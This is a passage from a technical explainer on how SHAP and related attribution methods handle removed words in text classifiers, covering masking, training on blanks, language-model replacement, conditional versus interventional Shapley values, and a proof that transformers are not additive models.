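Training the model to expect blanks lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of only 0.7 points across six classification tasks. The largest drop was 1.46 points, on a task about clinical trial findings, while accuracy on a fact-checking task rose by 0.06 points.

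### How the explanations changed

Hase and colleagues then graded explanations with a standard measure called sufficiency. It keeps only the words that an explanation marks as important, between 5% and 50% of the text, and records how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. A small fall is good, because it means that those few words account for the prediction. Here are three of the methods they graded on SNLI, in percentage points:

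| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Training on blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |

Random search tries about a thousand random sets of words and keeps the best. With ordinary training, it found sets that left the classifier slightly more confident than the complete text did, which is why the score is negative. After training on blanks, the best sets lowered the classifier's confidence by 15 points. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a fragment that happens to push the confidence to an extreme. Negative scores alone don't prove this, because classifiers trained on blanks also have them on some tasks with long documents, where removing irrelevant passages could well help.

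The opposite measure, comprehensiveness, removes the important words and records how far the model's confidence falls, so a large value is good. For random search, training the model to expect blanks lowered comprehensiveness from 55.78 to 31.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text. Hase and colleagues warn against choosing ordinary classifiers for their better explanation scores, which come partly from behaviour that nobody intended.

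The ranking of the methods also changed. Anchors, which looks for a set of words that almost guarantees the prediction, beats LIME by 8 points in the first column and loses to it by about 4 in the second. A researcher using this test to choose between them would have picked a different one for each classifier.

None of these experiments computes SHAP values. LIME comes closest, because Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of weighted regression to partial texts. The training recipe also needs to change to suit SHAP, because it uses partial texts that keep at most half of the tokens, while SHAP gives about half of its weight to texts that keep more than half. SHAP does fit the recipe better than a search method in one respect, because it evaluates random coalitions while a search selects unusual ones. Hase and colleagues briefly tried training on the partial texts that real explanation methods produce.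 This took a lot of computation, the explanations kept changing as the model changed, and the resulting scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary classifiers.

The resulting explanations describe the retrained model. A firm that wants to know why its existing classifier rejected an application can't find out by training a second one, even if the second is almost as accurate, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. Hase and colleagues make this criticism of EVAL-X, an evaluation method that trains a separate model on partial inputs and uses it to grade explanations of the first. Their own approach avoids the problem only if the firm replaces the old classifier with the retrained one. People who use a model through a company's paid interface usually can't do that.

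### A model that learns what absence is

Training on blanks can start earlier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore damaged text. In the basic form of this training, a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the probability that each token turns into [MASK], and the model predicts the original value of the masked tokens. At $t=0.1$ nearly all the text is visible, and at $t=1$ none of it is.

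BERT learned from masked text as well, but its original training hid only about 15% of the tokens. Diffusion training covers every degree of damage, and this suits the Shapley value remarkably well. If $t$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the probability that exactly $k$ of $N$ tokens disappear is

$$\int_0^1\binom{N}{k}t^k(1-t)^{N-k}\,dt=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

whatever $k$ is. Every number of missing tokens is equally common in training, just as every coalition size has the same total weight in a Shapley value.

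Madsen and colleagues consider an explanation trustworthy only if the model was trained on the kinds of altered inputs used to test it. They criticize SHAP and similar methods because the usual replacements for a word, such as zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks, don't meet this condition, so the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs. Steerling-8B learned during training that [MASK] means there is no information at that position.

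With ideal training, such a model would also remove the need to average. Its prediction for a token $y$ from the visible tokens $x_S$ would satisfy

$$p(y\mid x_S)=\sum_{h}p(h\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,h)$$

where $h$ runs over all the ways to fill the gaps. The right-hand side is the average that SHAP's definition calls for, and the model would deliver it from a single masked text. The equation holds for probabilities. Madsen and colleagues score changes in the logit, the raw number from which the model computes a probability, and an average of logits generally differs from the logit of an average.

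They also don't compute Shapley values. They use a leave-one-out score, which is the change in the logit when [MASK] replaces one token alone. In the masked version of "not bad" in the earlier table, removing either word takes the output from 2 to −2, so each word would score 4. The scores add up to 8, four times the difference between the review and a blank text. Training the model with [MASK] makes its output for "[MASK] bad" trustworthy, but the two words still interact.

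This approach requires training a new model. Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The model has other parts designed for interpretability, so these figures don't isolate the effect of masking. Madsen and colleagues note that an earlier paper had already fine-tuned models on masked text, which takes less computing power and is closer to what Hase and colleagues did.

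Most large language models have no comparable state. They learn to predict each token from the tokens before it, with none of those removed. As Madsen and colleagues point out, the standard objective doesn't normally include masking, so the model has no chance to learn what a blank means.

### Is [MASK] harmless in other models?

Two other papers from 2026 treat [MASK] as safe in such models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures how the interactions between words change when a prompt's format changes, in 50 open language models. It uses [MASK] on the grounds that the token cancels a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from the same university group, makes the same claim in the same words. It studies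 what a small model retains when it learns from a larger one, using GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models, all of which learned by predicting the next token.

Neither paper supports the claim by comparing removal methods. Both rely on a theorem that guarantees that the interactions add up to the model's output for every masked text, but the theorem, like the Shapley axioms, holds for any outputs. If the model had responded to "not [MASK]" with an absurd −7 instead of −2, the interaction in "not bad" would have been 11 instead of 6, and the effects would still have added up to the review's score of 2. The prompt-sensitivity paper adds an empirical finding, that the strongest 3% to 5% of the interactions reproduce the outputs with little error. This suggests that the outputs for masked texts follow a fairly simple pattern, but a model's response to unfamiliar input can also follow a simple pattern.

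The paper's appendix lists the token that each of the 50 models received in place of a word. None of the models had learned to treat that token as a blank. Llama 2, Mistral and InternLM2 received the unknown token. Llama 2's tokenizer breaks unfamiliar characters into bytes, so its training text would hardly ever have contained that token. Llama 3 received a reserved token that was also used for padding. Most of the Qwen models and all the OLMo 2 models received the token that marks the end of a text, and two sizes of Qwen3 received one that pads images.

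The end-of-text token is perhaps the worst choice on the list, because the model has learned that it separates one document from the next. If this token replaces "green" in "He is a green hand", the model is likely to treat "hand" as the start of a new document and disregard the words before it. The replacement could therefore weaken the connection between all the words to the left of "green" and all those to its right, and an interaction score would attribute that weakening to "green".

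Some of this error may cancel in the paper's main results, because each model receives the same blank under both versions of the prompt, but it may remain when the paper compares different models. For example, in the comparison of Qwen3 models by size, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models received the image-padding token, while the smaller and larger ones received the end-of-text token.

Even using a genuine [MASK] would not be enough to support the two papers' claim. BERT is the ordinary model most likely to handle [MASK] well, because [MASK] appeared throughout its original training. Yet when Hase and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on blanks, robustness improved with every removal method they tried, including [MASK], so the classifiers with ordinary training had not been handling [MASK] as well as they could. The claim is plausible for a model like Steerling-8B or a classifier trained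 on blanks, but the evidence is against it for the models studied in the two papers.

For a left-to-right model, SHAP's three dots may be a better stand-in for a removed word than an end-of-text token. Writers use them to mark words left out of a quotation, so the model has probably learned from many texts in which they stand for missing words. But writers also use them for a pause, and "The film was … bad" reads more like hesitation than a sentence with a word missing.

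## Replacing the missing word with a language model's guesses

Replacing a word with a mask token or three dots, or simply deleting it, gives the classifier a text with a missing word. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) instead replaced the word with words that a language model predicts for that position.

Harbecke and Alt give the example of the review "It's a masterpiece." Deleting the last word leaves "It's a .", which is no longer a sentence. Suppose a classifier rates every broken sentence as negative. Deleting almost any word from this review then lowers the rating, so even "a" seems to make the review positive. In a negative review such as "It's a disaster.", the same deletions leave the rating negative, so "disaster" seems not to matter. In both reviews, the importance scores reflect the classifier's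 response to bad grammar. Harbecke and Alt did not measure how real classifiers rate broken sentences.

### Averaging over the likely words

Their score for a word $x_i$ is the drop in the classifier's output $f$ when the word goes missing:

$$r(x_i)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without that word. The last term has no value until something fills the gap, so they estimate it as an average:

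$$f(x_{\setminus i})\approx\sum_{w}p_{LM}(w\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x_{\setminus i},w)$$

A language model takes the text with the gap and gives each possible word $w$ a probability. The classifier then rates the text with $w$ in the gap, and the formula averages these ratings, weighted by the probabilities. In an invented example, the language model fills "It's a ___." with "classic" (0.3), "masterpiece" (0.2), "disaster" (0.3) or "failure" (0.2), and the classifier rates the first two texts 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.5, so "masterpiece" scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The likely replacements for "a" all leave the review favourable, so "a" scores about zero.

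Harbecke and Alt sampled 100 replacements from BERT for each removed word. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the replacements for "forced" included "cold" and "warm". With "cold", the classifier labeled the review negative with certainty, but with "warm", the probability of a negative label was 0.0007. "Forced" scored low when it was simply deleted and high when it was replaced with BERT's samples. The new score is high because it compares "forced" with the words that usually appear in its place, and reviewers often use a more positive word there.

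The new scores correlated only moderately with those from deletion, at 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for a grammatical correctness task. The two methods disagree, but the correlations don't show which is right.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, arrived at nearly the same method. They compute the same average, $m_i$, and compare it with the original output in log-odds:

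$$a_i=\log_2\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}-\log_2\frac{m_i}{1-m_i}$$

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and running the classifier with each one in the gap would be slow. Using only the words with a probability above 0.00001, about 791 per gap, and rescaling the average accordingly gave scores almost identical to those from the whole vocabulary.

One of their examples is "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, giving the comma a score of about 2.5 on the log-odds scale. Replacing it with "a" only lowers the probability to 0.977. The method also showed that "bit" next to "disappointing" counted against a negative verdict, since stronger words such as "very" could have stood there. Replacing "bit" with a padding token did not reveal this.

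Both averages are closer to the conditional expectation in SHAP's written definition than a fixed mask is. For the coalition that lacks only word $i$, $m_i$ is that expectation, computed with BERT's probabilities instead of the true ones.

Filling in the missing word requires some model of language, because counting matching texts doesn't work. A single word appears in many texts, but four or five words in fixed positions often match only the sentence they came from, just as a single value identified the rare row in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. Once a coalition matches only that sentence, $v(S)$ equals the output for the full text, so adding the remaining words doesn't change it.

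### Many gaps at once

Both methods remove one word at a time, but SHAP needs values for coalitions with many gaps. Kim and colleagues extend their formula to two gaps by multiplying the probability of one filler given the visible words by the probability of the other given the visible words and the first filler. With 791 candidates per gap, a single pair of gaps takes about 626,000 runs of the classifier. Sampling a few complete fillings would take far fewer runs.

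Sampling doesn't improve the guesses, though. Harbecke and Alt mention combining their method with SHAP and warn that the language model's error could grow as more words are removed. BERT's training hid only a small share of the tokens, so Kim and colleagues stopped their evaluation after replacing 20% of them. SHAP usually hides far more. The classifier would receive fluent sentences, but BERT would have to produce them from inputs unlike its training data. A diffusion language model such as Steerling-8B should handle such inputs better.

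The choice of language model also affects the explanation. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, even though the classifier stayed the same.

For tables, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes how to get the average without generating fillers, by training a second model to predict the first model's output from the visible features alone. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the conditional expectation, so a well-trained second model returns $v(S)$ directly. For text, this would resemble training on blanks, except that the firm could keep its existing classifier and the second network would only estimate that classifier's average output. Any error in the second network would carry over into the scores.

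### A test that favoured its own method

Kim and colleagues tested their scores by replacing the highest-scoring words one after another and tracking the classifier's confidence. They used BERT's suggestions as replacements to avoid broken sentences. If the scores are good, confidence drops quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. Their method's area was 0.497, compared with 0.528 for padding tokens and 0.517 for the unknown token.

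Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced the result and suspected the test, because both the method and the test relied on BERT's replacements. They added plain deletion as a competitor and ran a second version of the test that deletes words. They used film reviews from SST-2 and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the important words. Lower numbers are better:

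| How the test removes words | Film reviews, scored with BERT's guesses | Film reviews, scored by deletion | Sentence pairs, scored with BERT's guesses | Sentence pairs, scored by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores better when the test removes words the way that method does, so neither row is good evidence for either method. Results on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the measures that Hase and colleagues used, are not good evidence either, because both measures also remove words.

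Image classifiers have this problem too. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on more than 2,000 photographs with over 15 explanation methods. The ranking of the methods changed with whatever replaced the removed pixels, such as black, noise or an average colour. They also proved that this happens for linear models. One group of methods is optimal if the test replaces pixels with zeros, and a different group is optimal if it adds random noise. The instability is therefore not limited to complex networks, though the experiments did not measure how large it is for text.

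Pham and colleagues also used tests that don't measure a fixed classifier's confidence. One removes the highest-scoring words from all the training and test reviews, trains new classifiers on what is left, and measures their accuracy. The better the scores identify useful words, the more accuracy should fall. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for scores from deletion and 76.2% for scores from BERT's guesses, compared with 89.2% for words chosen at random. The 1.6-point gap between the two methods was statistically significant ($p=0.037$), but the other five comparisons showed no significant difference. If the methods were equally good, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result in six comparisons, so this is best read as a tie.

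Deleting words identified the words that people had marked as important better than replacing them with BERT's guesses did. On film reviews, deletion had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.534, against 0.519 for replacement. The gap was much wider on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension passages averaging 299 tokens, where deletion scored 0.232 and replacement 0.093. Replacement had higher precision on the film reviews but missed more of the marked words. On MultiRC, it identified only 6% of the marked words, compared with 29% for deletion.

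### Words that the context gives away

The method missed these words because BERT can easily guess them from context. One film review calls its subject "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". If we hide "stepping", BERT predicts it with a probability of 0.979, and if we hide "stone" instead, it predicts that with a probability of 0.976. The original review therefore gets almost all the weight in the average over replacements.

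Let $p$ be the probability of the original word and $\bar f$ the classifier's average output over the other candidates. Then

$$f(x)-\bigl[p\,f(x)+(1-p)\,\bar f\,\bigr]=(1-p)\bigl[f(x)-\bar f\,\bigr]$$

With $p=0.979$, the score of "stepping" can't exceed 0.021, even if every other guess would reverse the classifier's prediction. This limit comes from BERT, so it holds for any classifier. Pham and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times. The scores of "stepping" and "stone" stayed near zero each time.

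Words like these are common. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of the words in the film reviews and 65% in the long passages, and its correct first guesses had an average probability of more than 0.8. Across all words in the film reviews, randomising the classifier reversed the sign of 62% of the scores from BERT's guesses and 71% of those from deletion. Using the guesses therefore makes the scores less sensitive to the classifier, but they still depend heavily on it.

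Pham and colleagues describe the near-zero scores as inevitable, which is a little too strong for the log-odds that Kim and colleagues use. If a classifier's output is 0.999 and replacing a word with any alternative would bring it to 0, the word still gets a log-odds score of about 4.5 at $p=0.979$. The score is near zero only if the output is less extreme or the alternatives, such as "rolling", hardly change it.

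This also weakens one of Kim and colleagues' arguments. They report that words tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with their method and 0.175 with padding tokens, and count this as a success. But many neutral words are articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which BERT can easily guess, so their scores would be low even if the classifier depended on them.

Picard and colleagues describe a similar failure with pictures. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A generative model that fills in the missing background will generate more snow, and one that replaces the dog may generate snow there too. The resulting picture looks natural, but it again contains the snow that the classifier uses to recognise huskies.

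### One missing word or half of them

Pham and colleagues offer a second reason why realistic replacements didn't help, which is that there was little to repair. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy a classifier loses under each kind of removal:

| What happens to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Long passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
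| About half the words deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

The first row probably understates the problem with deletion. Accuracy changes only when the predicted label flips, but a deletion can badly distort the score without flipping the label, as when removing the comma lowered a positive prediction's score from 0.979 to 0.890. Still, a classifier evidently handles one deletion much better than ten.

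SHAP belongs with the last row because it also removes about half the words on average. We therefore can't infer much about SHAP from the poor results for single-word replacement. Pham and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment with LIME, in which they filled all the gaps in each partial text with BERT's first guesses because averaging over many guesses would have taken too long.

In the retraining test, LIME did better with BERT's guesses than without them in all nine settings, by between 0.1 and 6.6 points. The settings varied in how many words the test removed and whether it deleted or replaced them. This result is encouraging for SHAP, although sampled replacement did poorly in Hase and colleagues' accuracy comparison.

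The improvement looks smaller when LIME is compared with the simplest method, leave-one-out, which simply deletes one word at a time. In the six settings where both were tested, leave-one-out beat ordinary LIME every time, while LIME with BERT's guesses won three and lost three against it. Realistic replacement therefore made LIME about as good as leave-one-out, but LIME needs a thousand partial texts per review, compared with about twenty for leave-one-out.

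Using BERT's guesses did not improve agreement with the words people highlighted. LIME's F1 score was 0.568 with deletion and 0.557 with BERT's guesses, and training BERT further on film reviews made no difference. This is probably because the two tests measure different things. The performance of new classifiers drops most when they lose words that carry information about the verdict, whereas the human highlights cover whole phrases with a strong sentiment, including any "a" or "of" inside them. A method can therefore get better at finding informative words without matching the highlights more closely.

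Like EVAL-X, the retraining test evaluates explanations of one classifier by training other classifiers. A method could therefore do well on the test despite describing the original classifier poorly, if it describes the reviews accurately.

### "Hot air"

One of the sentence pairs contains the phrase "hot air balloons", and BERT can restore "hot" and "air" almost perfectly from the words around them. A simplified example shows how this affects the scores. Suppose all texts have two words, and a model outputs 1 if the first word is "hot" and 0 otherwise, ignoring the second word. In the data, "hot" and "air" always occur together, and "hot air" is so rare that the model's average output is close to 0.

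To explain the output for "hot air", we remove one word at a time and have a perfect language model fill the gap. The model recovers the missing word from the other one each time, so the output stays at 1 and both words score 0, even though the output is 1 higher than average entirely because of "hot".

The conditional Shapley value uses the same fillings but also counts the cases where a word joins an empty text. Each word can be inferred from the other, so $v(\text{hot})=v(\text{air})=1$. The first word to join raises the value from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each word 1/2.

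Independent filling-in takes the missing word from any text in the data, whatever the visible word is. The value is still 1 when we keep "hot", but it is 0 when we keep "air", because the first word is then almost never "hot".

| Method | "hot" | "air" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with conditional replacement | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value with conditional replacement | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value with independent filling-in | 1 | 0 |

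The Shapley value thus fixes the worst problem with input marginalization. In half of all orders, "stepping" is added before "stone", when BERT can't predict it as easily, so it can receive some credit. But the Shapley value also introduces a different problem by giving "air" half the credit, even though the model doesn't use that word.

Plain deletion gives 1 and 0 here, provided the model still checks for "hot" in a one-word text. This fits Pham and colleagues' results. Deletion makes clumsy sentences, but it doesn't put the missing word back.

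### True to the model or true to the data

Statisticians and computer scientists had been arguing about this choice for tabular data since at least 2019. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) took SHAP's written definition as the standard and warned that Kernel SHAP can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, because it assumes that features are independent. They developed better estimates of the conditional expectation to correct this. By their standard, the scores of 1 and 0 for "hot air" are an error.

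Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the definition was wrong and the shortcut was right. They distinguish observing a value from setting it. Observing "air" as the second word reveals that the first is "hot", but setting the second word to "air" doesn't change the first. A program's inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does, one sets it and leaves the others alone. Their own example is the "hot air" model with the phrase making up half the data. The average output is then 1/2, and the conditional Shapley value gives the irrelevant feature 1/4. They asked others to stop "improving" SHAP as Aas and colleagues had.

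Both supporters and critics of conditional values appeal to fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an analyst who must make sure that a model ignores a certain feature. The model does ignore it, but the conditional values credit the feature anyway, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the model uses it. In a linear diabetes model with ten features, the seven that the model didn't use still got nonzero scores.

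Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, worried about the opposite mistake. They trained a network to predict from census data whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the people. With independent filling-in, the overall score for sex fell to zero, as if the model no longer treated men and women differently, but the conditional scores hardly changed. Someone on Janzing's side could answer that the zero is correct, because the network ignores the sex column and now gets the same information from other columns. But the zero can't show whether the predictions have become any fairer.

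Frye and colleagues also object that independent filling-in gives the model nonsensical inputs. They tested this on artificial data with twenty features that normally agree with one another, using a model that detected every outlier. In each outlier, five features disagreed with the rest, so a correct explanation would give those five the highest scores. With independent filling-in, between a quarter and two thirds of the explanations failed to do this, depending on the noise. Mixing values from different rows had created new outliers, which the model also detected. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

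This argument is stronger for text than for most tabular data, because a classifier's output on a mixture such as "The swimmer to go to the bank" is weak evidence of how it processed the original text.

Kumar and colleagues called the choice a catch-22 because both options have serious faults. They pointed out the problem of unrealistic inputs and also showed that conditional scores depend on how many features carry the same information. Suppose our example had a third word, "balloon", and the three words occurred only together. Each word would then get 1/3, so the score of "hot" would drop from 1/2 even though the model still uses only that word. This can also happen when a tokenizer splits a name into pieces that predict each other.

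Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is wrong and that they suit different purposes. They tried both on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each borrower, they set the highest-scoring features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the independent version's scores, because those scores identified the features that the model responds to. Their other test used the activity of 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response. The conditional version found more of the 40, because the model used only some of the genes in groups that vary together, while the conditional scores spread the credit across each group.

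They recommend being true to the model for most explanations. But both of their models were linear, and a linear model behaves as predictably on odd combinations of values as on ordinary ones. Their test therefore could not reveal the weakness that Frye and colleagues exposed, which a transformer given scrambled text is much more likely to have.

Conditional scores can also be made more informative by splitting each one into two parts, as Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) do in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*. One part is the effect of setting the feature, and the other is the effect of what it reveals about the hidden features. In "hot air", the 1/2 for "hot" comes entirely from setting it, and the 1/2 for "air" comes entirely from what it reveals about "hot", so a reader can see that the model doesn't use "air". Another defence changes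 the axiom that conditional scores violate. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) requires a feature's score to be zero only when neither the model nor the distribution of the data depends on that feature. The distribution depends on "air", so its 1/2 no longer violates the axiom. This makes the scores consistent, but they still don't show which features the model used.

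Researchers still disagree about whether to use the conditional version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the standard one, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy.

Replacing a missing word with a language model's guesses makes the replacement conditional on the remaining words. Suppose a firm wants to know whether its CV screener reacts to the word "she". If "her" appears later in the sentence, leave-one-out with BERT's guesses may give "she" a score near zero even if the screener depends on it. A conditional Shapley value may credit "she" for the effect of "her". Deletion removes the word, but the screener may then react to the broken sentence. The firm would learn more by changing every "she" and "her" to "he" and "his" and comparing the outputs, which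 takes one extra run of the screener and no Shapley values.

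## A proof that transformers are not additive, and an explanation built on attention

Whether SHAP replaces removed words with mask tokens or with BERT's guesses, it still gives each word one score. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) object to these scores in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They prove that a transformer can't be an additive model, whose output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each word, and conclude that one number per word can't describe how a transformer behaves.

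### Why an average can't keep adding

Suppose an additive model starts at zero and gives "perfect" 1.5 points wherever it appears. It outputs 1.5 for "perfect", 3 for "perfect perfect" and 15 for ten copies. The proof shows that a simplified transformer, with one layer and no information about word order, gives all these texts the same output:

1. All $k$ copies of the word start with the same embedding, so they have the same query, the same key and the same content vector $u$.
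2. Every copy therefore gets the same attention score, and softmax gives each one a weight of $1/k$.
3. The attention output is $\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}u=u$, whatever $k$ is.
4. The rest of the network receives only $u$ and the word's own embedding. Neither depends on $k$, so the output doesn't either.

An additive model's output must change when a second copy of a word is added, unless the word has zero weight in that position. Therefore, no setting of the transformer's parameters can reproduce an additive model, except a trivial one whose output is constant or depends only on the first word. The proof also covers additive models that give a word different weights in different positions.

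The same argument applies to every later layer, because after the first layer all the copies still share one vector, which is the same for every $k$. In a decoder such as GPT-2, the third copy averages three vectors and the tenth averages ten, but the vectors are identical, so their averages are too.

Real transformers add position information to each embedding, so the copies are no longer identical. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little practical difference. They say the later parts of the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text to turn averages back into sums, and there are far too many texts for a network of BERT's size to store.

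This argument is weaker than the proof, because the network doesn't need to store any texts. A sum is an average multiplied by the number of words, and BERT can work out that number. It puts a special token, [CLS], before every text and classifies the text from that token's final vector. If attention is spread evenly over [CLS] and $n$ words, [CLS] gets a weight of $1/(n+1)$, from which the network can compute the length. The rest of the network then only has to rescale the average, which a wide enough network can approximate closely. So the impossibility holds for the simplified transformer, but whether BERT and GPT-2 are additive depends on what they learn in training.

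### Ten words and a linear rule

Leemann and colleagues tested this with an artificial language of ten words. "Good", "best" and "perfect" were worth 0.6, 1 and 1.5 points, "ok", "bad" and "worst" were worth −0.6, −1 and −1.5, and the other four words were worth zero. They generated random texts averaging 15 words, added up the points to get the log-odds of a positive label, and drew each label using those odds. Then they trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts and tested them on "perfect" repeated an increasing number of times. The log-odds the models produced stayed almost constant instead of rising by 1.5 per word, and adding layers made no difference. Simple fully connected networks followed the additive rule well.

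The test texts were very unusual, though. "Perfect" made up one word in twenty, so a random ten-word text consists entirely of "perfect" about once in ten trillion draws. Under the rule, the log-odds of a training text have a standard deviation of about 2.4, while a text of ten copies of "perfect" has log-odds of 15. The fully connected networks succeeded, so the sum could be learned from the training data, but the experiment still measures how the transformers extrapolate.

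The transformers were much closer to additive on ordinary texts from the same language. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model to each transformer's outputs on 10,000 new texts, and its mean squared error was between 0.20 and 0.51. The rule's log-odds have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs varied about as much, the linear models accounted for more than 90% of that variation.

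The failure is easy to see in very short texts. The table shows the rounded outputs of a four-layer BERT next to those of an additive model with separate weights for the first and second positions. The last column shows SLALOM, the replacement Leemann and colleagues propose.

| Text | BERT | Additive model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
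| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

To match the first four texts, the additive model must give almost all the weight to the first position. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect" and 2.6 for "perfect worst", while BERT's output is close to the average of the two words' scores.

### Is a SHAP score a prediction?

None of this involves SHAP until we decide what a SHAP score means. Leemann and colleagues treat it as a prediction: if a word scores 0.8, removing it should lower the output by 0.8. The scores are then the weights of an additive model. Lundberg and Lee give them some grounds for this, because they present any explanation as a model in its own right and define theirs as

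$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $M$ is the number of features. Kernel SHAP fits this equation to the model's outputs on partial inputs.

The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* rejects that reading. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over many coalitions, not the change in output when the feature is removed, and unlike LIME it provides no model for predicting the output for a changed input. The axioms are consistent with this, since local accuracy requires $g$ to match the model on the complete input but does not constrain how well it fits partial inputs.

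The phrase "not bad" shows how much the two readings can differ. With deletion, the scores were 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Both are correct as averages. As predictions of the classifier's output for each word alone, both are too high by 3, half of the interaction of 6, because the classifier actually gives −1 to "not" and −3 to "bad".

The defence also has mathematical support. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) splits a model's function into single-feature effects and interactions among two or more features, and shows that Shapley values are linear combinations of all these terms.

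The proof adds less to the case against SHAP than the paper suggests, because SHAP does not require an additive model. Kumar and colleagues had already called the Shapley value "conceptually limited for non-additive models", without referring to transformers.

SHAP also doesn't need one set of weights for all texts, because it computes new scores for each text. The additive model in the table failed because it had to fit all five texts at once. For one of these texts, "worst perfect", deletion gives Shapley values of −2.55 and 2.55, assuming that BERT outputs 0 for an empty text. These values predict the output of each word alone to within 0.05. For "perfect perfect", however, each copy gets 1.25, although one copy alone produces the full 2.5.

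The proof also does not apply directly to SHAP's default setting for text. It compares texts of different lengths, while replacing each removed word with [MASK] keeps the length fixed. Consider a transformer that spreads its attention evenly over the ten words of a review, where mask tokens contribute zero, and outputs the average. Restoring a word always adds one tenth of that word's content, whichever other words are present, so this transformer is exactly additive over the review's masked versions. If words were deleted instead, the average would be over fewer words and the transformer would no longer be additive.

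Leemann and colleagues also ran SHAP on the repeated "perfect" texts. The scores for BERT and GPT-2 were above the true 1.5 for short texts and below it for long ones. The researchers count this as a failure to recover the rule behind the data, which matters to a scientist who trains a model in order to learn about its subject. But if BERT outputs 2.5 however many copies it receives, equal shares of 2.5, 1.25 and 0.83 for one, two and three copies describe BERT correctly. The transformer hadn't learned the rule, so no faithful explanation of it could have recovered that rule.

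The objection therefore holds when people use SHAP scores to predict what the classifier will do if words are removed, and people do use them that way. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong as averages. But defending them as averages makes them harder to use, because an average over fragments helps with few of the questions people want an explanation to answer.

### A value and an importance for each word

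Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the additive model with one that resembles attention, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token a value $c_i$ and an importance $s_i$, and predicts the log-odds of the positive class as a weighted average:

$$g(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i c_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A token's value is the output when the token appears alone, and its importance determines how much it counts alongside other tokens. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it. Adding the same number to every importance doesn't change the output, so SLALOM also fixes the sum of the importances.

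A small transformer can represent this formula exactly. Conversely, if a model follows the formula, a few runs are enough to find its parameters. One-word texts give the values, and two-word texts give the weights. For "worst perfect", the weight of "perfect" is

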